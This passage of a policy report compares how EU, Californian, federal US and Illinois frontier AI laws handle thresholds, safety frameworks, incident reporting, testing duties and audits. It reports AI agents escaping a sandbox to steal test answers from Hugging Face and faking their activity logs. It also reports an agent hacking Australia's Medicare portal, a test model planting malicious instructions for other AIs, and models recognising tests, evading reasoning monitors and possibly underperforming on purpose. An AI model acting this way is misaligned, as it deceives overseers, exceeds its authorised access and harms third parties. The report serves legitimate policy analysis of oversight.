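The EU's test for systemic risk does not depend on the provider's revenue or spending. The European Commission can decide that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

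Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters, and the size or quality of the training data;
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and how well it learns new tasks;
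- the number of business users and of registered end users.

The annex gives only one figure, 10,000 registered business users in the EU. If at least that many have access to a model, the Act presumes that its reach gives it a high impact on the market. The annex does not assign weights to its criteria, so the Commission can designate a cheap model mainly because it performs well. Bommasani and colleagues cite the annex and the panel as examples of the flexibility that a single threshold lacks.

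A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation six months or more after the decision, and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since that decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. This process suits models that have since fallen behind the frontier. A provider that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start would have to go to the EU's courts.

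Designation tends to come late. A provider that crosses 10^25 FLOP knows it has to notify the Commission. A provider below that threshold would have to conclude that its own model matches the best in the world, and it has little reason to volunteer this. So in practice the AI Office or the panel has to notice the model, probably after release, when the weights may already be public.

Official discretion is also harder for companies to plan around than a numerical threshold, and a government could use it against a company it dislikes. Published criteria and access to a court reduce that danger but don't remove it.

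### Five developers under three sets of rules

The five developers below are invented. AI spending is the total for the last 36 months.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rich incumbent:** 3 × 10^26 operations, $100 billion yearly revenue, $60 billion AI spending | Presumed systemic risk | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
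| **Lab with no revenue:** 2 × 10^26 operations, $3 billion AI spending, model used only in-house | Above the line, but outside the rules until it offers the model, or a product built on it, in the EU | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large; it passes the spending test and fails the revenue test |
| **Mid-sized firm:** 4 × 10^25 operations, $2 billion yearly revenue, $4 billion AI spending | Presumed systemic risk, which it may rebut | Not covered | Not covered |
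| **Distiller:** 7 × 10^24 operations, $30 million yearly revenue, $40 million AI spending, abilities close to the best | Only the ordinary duties, unless the Commission designates the model | Not covered | Not covered |
| **Fine-tuner:** adds 10^22 operations to another company's model of 1.2 × 10^26; $800 million yearly revenue, $150 million AI spending | Not the provider of a new model, because it added far less than a third of the original compute | Probably not covered; a large frontier developer if the original training counts | Probably not covered; a frontier developer, not large, if the original training counts |

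The lab with no revenue is the most worrying case. It has trained a model with twice the American threshold and spends about $1 billion a year. Yet none of the three texts imposes its heavier duties on the lab while the model stays in-house, even though the model could still be stolen or escape. Deleting the revenue condition would solve the problem in the federal bill.

Neither American text covers the mid-sized firm, because both apply their financial tests only to companies that have already passed the compute test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover this firm, whose AI spending averages $1.3 billion a year. It would also cover the incumbent, and the lab in any year when the lab spent more than $1 billion. It would not cover the distiller, which spends far less than that. Only the EU can place the distiller under the heavier duties, and then only if officials notice the model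 in time. A statute meant to cover both the lab and the distiller therefore needs a spending test and a power of designation.

The fine-tuner's duties depend on whether the compute used in the original training counts toward the fine-tuner's total. If that compute counts, California would impose its heavier duties on a company that added about one part in 12,000 to the model's training compute.

### Who may change the thresholds

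Under the July FRONTIER Act, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation but never lower them. The official would review them at least every two years, and an increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The official could use this power to release companies whose models have become ordinary and to adjust the money thresholds for inflation, but not to extend coverage to mid-sized firms or distillers.

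The bill is inconsistent here. It directs the Under Secretary to set thresholds that include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Lori Trahan's office, in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), calls the power "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk", but raising a threshold does not bring any more developers under the bill.

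*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the new office would be unprepared and underpowered. An office short of staff might want fewer companies to supervise, so it would have its own reason to use its power to narrow coverage.

The restriction presumably reassures startups that an agency can't extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. A floor on the compute threshold would give them much of the same reassurance. If the statute let the Under Secretary lower the threshold to 3 × 10^25 but no further, the office could cover the mid-sized firm without covering small developers.

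California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can propose higher or lower figures, or different definitions. It must consider whether developers could tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders could verify it, much as Bommasani and colleagues advised. California can therefore correct coverage that is too broad or too narrow, but not quickly, because the legislature must pass a bill to make any change, and the governor may veto it.

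The European Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act. This is a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, and update the criteria in Annex XIII. It could raise the threshold to exclude models that have fallen behind, or lower it as dangerous abilities come to require less compute, and it could designate individual models in the meantime.

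Even this power would not reach the lab that keeps its model in-house, because that gap comes from the AI Act's scope rather than a numerical threshold. Regulation also could not move the lab out of the federal bill's lowest tier. The bill requires revenue above a threshold, so a lab with no revenue would stay in that tier even if the threshold were zero. Congress would have to remove the revenue condition.

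## Published safety frameworks and incident reports

California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a large frontier developer to break its own published safety framework. The state does not have to decide how to make a model safe, which helps while the companies hold most of the expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, adds that the disclosures should give legislators evidence for later laws.

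### What developers must publish

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. using national, international and industry standards;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them;
3. reducing the risks that those assessments find;
4. reviewing assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
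5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure its own staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a model. For most of them, the report needs only basic product details, which are a contact address, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework. They can include all this in a system card, the technical document developers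 commonly publish with a new model.

The July text of the federal FRONTIER Act has nearly the same list for frameworks, but it leaves out the separate items on reducing risks and on the dangers of internal use. It then requires developers to review "such mitigation", although its only earlier mention of mitigation is about adopting widely accepted methods for it.

### Weak promises and changed promises

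SB 53 specifies the topics a framework must cover but not how strict it must be. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer could write that it uses outside assessors "where appropriate" and comply without ever hiring one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

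In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework that promised to assess each new model for four risks (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign it a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges at least three violations of SB 53. OpenAI says it is confident it complies. It assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that policy includes no assessment for loss of control.

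The allegation is possible only because OpenAI promised something specific. If the attorney general acts on it, other developers may promise less. The case also suggests that a statute should require each developer to name one document as its legal framework, so that it can't publish one policy for the regulator and work from another.

Developers have also weakened their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The next month Anthropic narrowed the kinds of insider threats its stricter security standard had to protect against, about a week before it first applied that standard to a model. More recently, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, warned that many frontier companies are quietly walking back their commitments,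 as KQED reported.

Legislators have proposed three remedies:

- **Published reasons.** Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act also requires a justification within 30 days. This prevents quiet changes but doesn't prevent bad ones, since "our competitors do less" is a justification.
- **A ban on false statements.** SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not make them about compliance with their frameworks either. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The FRONTIER Act's ban is much narrower, because it covers only statements in a transparency report that the developer knows to be inaccurate. An executive who misled the public in an interview could put the company in breach of the California law but not the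 federal one.
- **Minimum requirements.** Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks, and would require a review of them every year.

Only minimum requirements directly address weak promises. But in the U.S. House of Representatives' text, the section that requires developers to have a framework doesn't mention the regulations that would set those minimums, and the penalties apply to violations of that section. A developer could argue that it has to do only what the section lists. Adding the phrase "and the regulations under section 3(b)" would resolve this.

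### What counts as an incident

A framework describes what a developer intends to do, while an incident report tells the government that something has gone wrong. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
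- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind of incident can be reportable before anyone is hurt. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find the same definition in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. They object that a government would want to know about such events before mass harm occurs.

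Arnold and Llerena's example is the escape of July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the facts might meet parts of that category's definition, but doubted that the breach demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

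On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That finding makes deception easier to prove but does not settle the question of catastrophic risk. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Two weeks later OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

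The FRONTIER Act removes the injury requirement for stolen weights and for loss of control. The June draft had already done so, but the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft left out deception, which the July bill restored. The new wording would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

Arnold and Llerena would go further and base reporting on what a government would learn from an event, such as a failed safeguard or an unexpected capability in hacking or biology. They argue that a developer often can't know whether a model deceived it until someone has investigated, and the report is supposed to prompt that investigation. This standard is vague, but they would let an agency make it clearer by refining the list of reportable events through regulations.

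### Deadlines

| Text | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Yes, except for deception |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | New York State | Yes, except for deception |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under Secretary; for the 24-hour report, law enforcement | No, except in the category for catastrophic harm |
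| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | A serious cybersecurity breach is enough |

The EU Code gives developers more time to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because they need longer to find out whether their model contributed to a death, and because an attack may still be spreading.

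A short deadline is reasonable only if the first report can be brief. California asks for the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Developers may amend the report later but don't have to. The Code requires regular updates and a final report after the incident is resolved. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and the details later when a rushed report would get in the way of the response. For the Hugging Face breach, those details would include how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings.

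### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

OpenAI had asked an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one agency, then hacked into Australia's Medicare portal on 19 June and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned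 of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

The table below shows how each text applies to these facts, assuming that the agent ran on a frontier model and that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the latest date consistent with the documents.

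| Text | Would OpenAI have had to report? | By when, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not: no injury, and no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI | No deadline; a reportable incident would have been due at the Office of Emergency Services by 27 August |
| RAISE Act | No, for the same reason; it also takes effect only in January 2027 | No deadline; a reportable incident would have been due by 15 August |
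| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably, as a loss of control | 15 August, to the Under Secretary |
| EU Code | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach, if the model was on the EU market | 17 August, to the AI Office |

OpenAI could contest the FRONTIER result by arguing that it never lost control, because it could have stopped the agent at any time. A definition that covered any unauthorised access by a model to someone else's computers would remove that argument.

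None of the four texts would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The reports go to the developer's own regulators, who might or might not pass them on. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could also ask to receive them, but the victim would have no such right. A statute should therefore include a separate duty to notify the owner of the affected system, through a contact that someone monitors.

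Shorter deadlines would also have helped less than they seem to. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. If it discovered the breach on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have saved 26 days. Any deadline that starts at discovery gives a developer a reason not to look hard for breaches, so it works properly only if developers must also monitor agents and review their logs promptly.

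### Internal use and redactions

SB 53 requires some reporting on models that a developer uses in-house, as OpenAI did with the Medicare agent. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that carries out few assessments has little to summarise. The FRONTIER Act has the same three-month default, but a developer needs the Under Secretary's agreement to use any other schedule.

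California exempts the internal-use summaries from public records requests and limits access to officials who need to know. The law expressly lets the state share incident and whistleblower reports with the federal government, but it doesn't mention these summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, since the summaries may be the documents most relevant to national security.

SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The FRONTIER Act improves on this by requiring developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. But it also lets them redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which make up most of a safety framework.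 A developer could therefore legally redact most of the document, unless the Under Secretary chooses to set standards for redactions.

### Whistleblower protection

Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company has ignored its framework. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

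These whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovers a concealed breach has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That limit makes little sense, because the people responsible for safety are already the most likely to hear of a problem through official channels.

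The July FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. The June draft had one that would have barred AI companies from retaliating against employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI laws. The omission is a poor fit for a bill that relies so heavily on developers' own reports. California's whistleblower rules might survive the bill's preemption clause, which concerns disclosures by developers rather than by their staff, but employees in states without such rules would get no whistleblower protection from the bill.

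## The duty to test models for dangerous capabilities

A testing duty requires a developer to look for dangerous abilities, because a developer that never looks has nothing to report until one of them does harm. The drafter has to decide which dangers the developer must test for, when it must test, how much effort it must put into the tests, which results require action, and what that action is.

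### The parts of a testing duty

A statute's list of dangers to test for normally follows its definition of harm, but it can include dangers that nobody knows how to test for. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews, clause by clause, a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The framework would make companies evaluate several risks, including loss of control and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI. Khan objects that neither has an accepted measurement, and that even tests for hacking and weapons lack agreed methods. Loss of control is especially hard to test. A biology test measures what a model can do, and an expert can mark the answers. A test for loss of control must also measure what the model tends to do when it has a chance to misbehave, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being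 tested.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers, who until recently mostly worked on the final version of a model, need to start earlier. Some of the worst loss-of-control risks arise while the developer is using the model in-house, and the July break-in at Hugging Face happened long before there was a final version to test. The in-house model can also be the strongest one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall than the company's Mythos 5. Earlier testing is practical, since METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already run a pilot assessment of the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Models can also gain new tools or more computing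 power to reason with after release, so the statute needs a rule for when to test again.

Tests can themselves cause damage. The Hugging Face break-in began as a test of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has also had an accident. CyberScoop reports that a model in its cyber tests planted malicious instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the developer's safeguards. A statute that requires such tests should also require the tester to contain them.

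A half-hearted test can miss some of a model's abilities. The same model does better with a search tool, more time to reason and software that lets it retry after a mistake. It may also refuse a dangerous task that it could perform. Testers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability. If the duty to test doesn't include elicitation, a developer can pass by testing lazily.

The result that triggers action should be fixed before the test. Otherwise the developer can decide afterwards that the score was acceptable. Developers do change their thresholds, and by its August report Anthropic had updated those for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be reasonable, since the early thresholds were partly guesses. But a threshold can be hard to apply even when it doesn't change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"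 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A developer can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. In November OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" rating for cyber capability and released it with safeguards. A statute has to specify whether a bad test result requires a report, more safeguards, restricted access or a halt.

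### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The copy of the article on the site RGPD, headed *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, does not specify any tests or a pass mark. Khan's findings suggest that testing for some of the risks is not yet standardised.

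Once European harmonised standards exist, a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply. Until then, a provider that does not follow the Code of Practice has to satisfy the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance" (*Article 55*).

Most of the substance is therefore in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025). It sets out a process of four steps:

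1. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory must consider the Code's four named risks. It must also look for others, using past incidents and what it knows of similar models, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
2. **Analyse each risk.** The provider gathers information from outside the model, such as research literature, incident data and expert interviews. It tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or just a word such as "moderate".
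3. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** For each of the four named risks, the provider defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It applies them with a safety margin that allows for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.
4. **Act on the answer.** The provider may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards, holds back or withdraws the model as necessary, and starts again from the first step.

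The Code's strictest testing requirements concern elicitation, which means bringing out the model's abilities. Testers must do this at least as well as the criminals in the relevant scenario would. They must give the model the tools it is likely to have in use and guard against it deliberately underperforming. The provider must give testers suitable access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. The provider must then send the AI Office a report on the model with the results, the methods and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official who reads those samples may notice that the model kept refusing or that a software bug stopped it, which they could not tell from a score alone.

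The Code requires the full process only before the model goes on the market and after certain later changes. During development, the provider need only run lighter automated tests at points it chooses, unless the results give it reason to do more. A provider could therefore use a strong model in-house for half a year without putting it through the full process.

A model is also exempt from outside evaluation if it is no more dangerous than an older "safe reference model". The newer model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the older one's, within a small margin, and the provider must have no other reason to expect more risk. This spares providers of minor models a lot of work. Models that went on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as references without having been through the process, if the provider knows them well and has no reasonable grounds to think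 their risks are unacceptable.

### What California requires

SB 53 requires only the testing that a large frontier developer describes in its own framework, so the strength of the duty depends on what the developer commits to there.

California's law mentions extensive internal use as a time for review, while the Code does not require full testing at that point. But California does not require a framework from frontier developers with revenue below $500 million, so they have no duty to test for anything.

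### One model under both laws

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue has signed the Code and wants to release a frontier model in both places. Its framework relies on a test of 200 laboratory problems that someone making a biological weapon would have to solve. A model that scores at least 70% enters a higher risk tier. The developer promises not to release such a model until its filter blocks at least 95% of the dangerous requests in a second test. The new model scores 74%, and the filter blocks 88%.

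| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the law require a biology test? | Yes, biological weapons fall under one of the four named risks | Only because the developer's framework promised one |
| Who chose 70% and 95%? | The developer, which must justify them to the AI Office | The developer; no official reviews them |
| May it release the model now? | Not unless it can show that the risk is acceptable anyway | No, because that would break its framework |
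| May it reduce the 95% to 85%? | Only if the risk is still acceptable; the AI Office gets the new framework, unredacted, within five business days of its adoption | Yes, if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days |
| What does the authority see? | The full framework, test results, methods and samples | The published framework and a summary, either of which may have redactions |

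The two laws give the same result as long as the developer keeps its promise, but they differ when it changes its mind. In California, the developer can weaken the filter requirement, publish its reasons and release the model, and the attorney general has no broken promise to sue over. In Europe, the Commission can still conclude after the same change that a filter that misses 12% of dangerous requests leaves too much risk.

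With 200 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the model's score is 0.74 ± 1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 200), or about 68% to 80%. A developer in a hurry could therefore argue that its model has not clearly crossed 70%. That argument is hard to sustain under the Code, because its safety margin has to count uncertainty against release. If the developer set the margin equal to this statistical error, about 6 percentage points, even a model that scored 64% would count as having crossed. In California, the developer writes the framework that determines whether uncertainty counts for or against release.

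### How far the tests can be trusted

The best recent evidence on hacking tests comes from AISI. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's earlier test networks contained a weak path for the model to find. This one followed many of the usual good practices in cyber defence and had no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

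| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network also had no security team watching it, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test shows that the models can do most of the hacking with their safeguards off, but because of these conditions it doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

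It also shows how quickly a test can become too easy. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the new network "to hold for a lot longer". Now that two models succeed every time, the pass rate can't distinguish them from stronger models.

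The running times show why elicitation matters. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours, so at least six of the 11 took at least that long. A tester who stopped every run at 40 hours would have recorded mostly failures and might have reported that the model was much less dangerous.

A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it is safe, even if the test is well run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, but it was one of the two models that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, although the other, unreleased model may have done the harder part. Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's network in every finished run, but in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that uses real software and hardware, it solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of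 the "Elite" ones. A developer whose threshold was "solves an Elite challenge" could truthfully report that the model was below it.

A statute that sets a refusal rate for a model's safeguards should also specify how many attempts the tester gets, because an attacker can try again after a refusal. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests for forbidden hacking help in its test set, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI watches high-risk accounts more closely, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

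Misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, is harder still to test for. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. If low capability is the main reason to think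 the risk is low, that reason weakens as models become more capable, whatever tests of their behaviour show.

Models that recognise tests make this worse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs than in earlier models that the model knew it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its own risk report, that such awareness may be more common than it believes and that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would seem safer in testing than it is.

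High scores are therefore more informative than low ones. A model can't break into a hardened network 12 times by accident, but a low score could mean that the model lacked the ability, had a small budget, refused or held back. Under a testing duty, a high score can reasonably trigger safeguards automatically, but a low score should be accepted only with evidence of how hard the testers tried and whether the model seemed to recognise the test.

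### Who should choose the tests

If legislators wrote the tests into the statute, every developer would know what it had to do, outsiders could compare results, and an official could not change the test to punish a company the government disliked. But Zero Energy took five months to build and failed to stop a model the first time AISI used it on the Astra models, and few legislatures amend technical laws in less than five months. Developers could also train their models to do well on a test named in the law. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, praises the July FRONTIER Act for leaving today's technical standards out of the statute. He expects such criteria to become misguided at best and inapplicable at worst, and thinks the model itself might one day be the wrong thing to regulate.

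King instead favors legislating for an outcome. Under the bill, licensed private verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are adequate to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Developers that count as large but not very large would only need an auditor to confirm that they follow their own framework. King compares the two tasks to grading an essay, where judging the argument takes much more work than checking that the student answered the question. An outcome standard can outlast any particular test, and verifiers can compete to find better methods. Its weakness is that two competent verifiers could read the same results and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. METR's difficulty with Anthropic's report suggests that such disagreements would be common for misalignment.

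The third option is for a regulator to set and update the methods. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues for binding government standards. Developers would contribute expertise, but a government authority would have the final say. Every frontier model would have to pass a substantive evaluation before public release and undergo more testing afterwards. ARI's main evidence is that the three leading developers have all abandoned or sidestepped safety promises in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop them. It adds that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. That claim is fair for the American state laws but too strong for the EU, where Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and the Commission can find that they haven't done enough.

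The objection to delegated standards is mostly about speed and capacity. Khan notes that to change binding requirements, a US agency has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons for each change, which protects against capture by the companies but takes time. The agency may also not have good standards to require yet. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan writes that four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

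King and ARI are closer than they first appear. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, so that it can supply shared test methods, and ARI would let approved private firms take over much of the checking once a market for it exists. The bill King praises also gives the government more control than he suggests, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks. They disagree about who should make the final decision when a developer concludes from its tests that a model is safe enough and another tester concludes that it isn't. ARI would leave that decision to the government. Under King's preferred bill, a private verifier would normally make it, and the Commerce Department would intervene only in an emergency.

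The evidence about tests favors ARI's position on authority and King's on what to keep out of the statute. A legislature can specify the dangers to test for, when to test, the duty to try as hard as a capable attacker, and the consequences of a bad result, because these change slowly. The tests themselves change too quickly to be written into the statute. A regulator could instead keep a list of recommended tests, which it can usually revise without the full procedure for binding rules, and let a developer use a different test if it shows that its own is at least as demanding. For loss of control, the list may be nearly empty for some time. The statute should then require the developer to explain what it could not test and to add safeguards for that uncertainty, so that the lack of a good test doesn't count as a pass.

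## Auditors, licensed verifiers and government testers

Legislators have proposed three kinds of outside check on a developer's judgement of its models. Suppose again that a developer has promised not to release a model until its filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests.

- A compliance auditor checks whether the developer kept the promise. If the filter blocks 96%, the auditor has no complaint, even if 96% is far too low.
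- A verifier judges whether the promise was good enough, and may conclude that the filter should block 99%.
- A government tester attacks the filter and counts what gets through.

### The compliance audit

Illinois was the first state to require an outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the yearly audit as a significant step beyond California and New York. According to the Daily Herald, legislators delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and clarified who may act as auditor, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic. Section 4(c) of the July FRONTIER Act uses much of the same wording as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, with some differences:

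| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer becomes large, if later | One year after enactment, or 90 days after the developer becomes large, if later |
| What the auditor checks | The framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk and public statements about risk | Compliance with the framework |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | The same, plus staff and systems, without delay |
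| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; the fee may not depend on the result | The same |
| What officials see | A redacted report | A redacted report under the audit section; the full text under the section on redactions |

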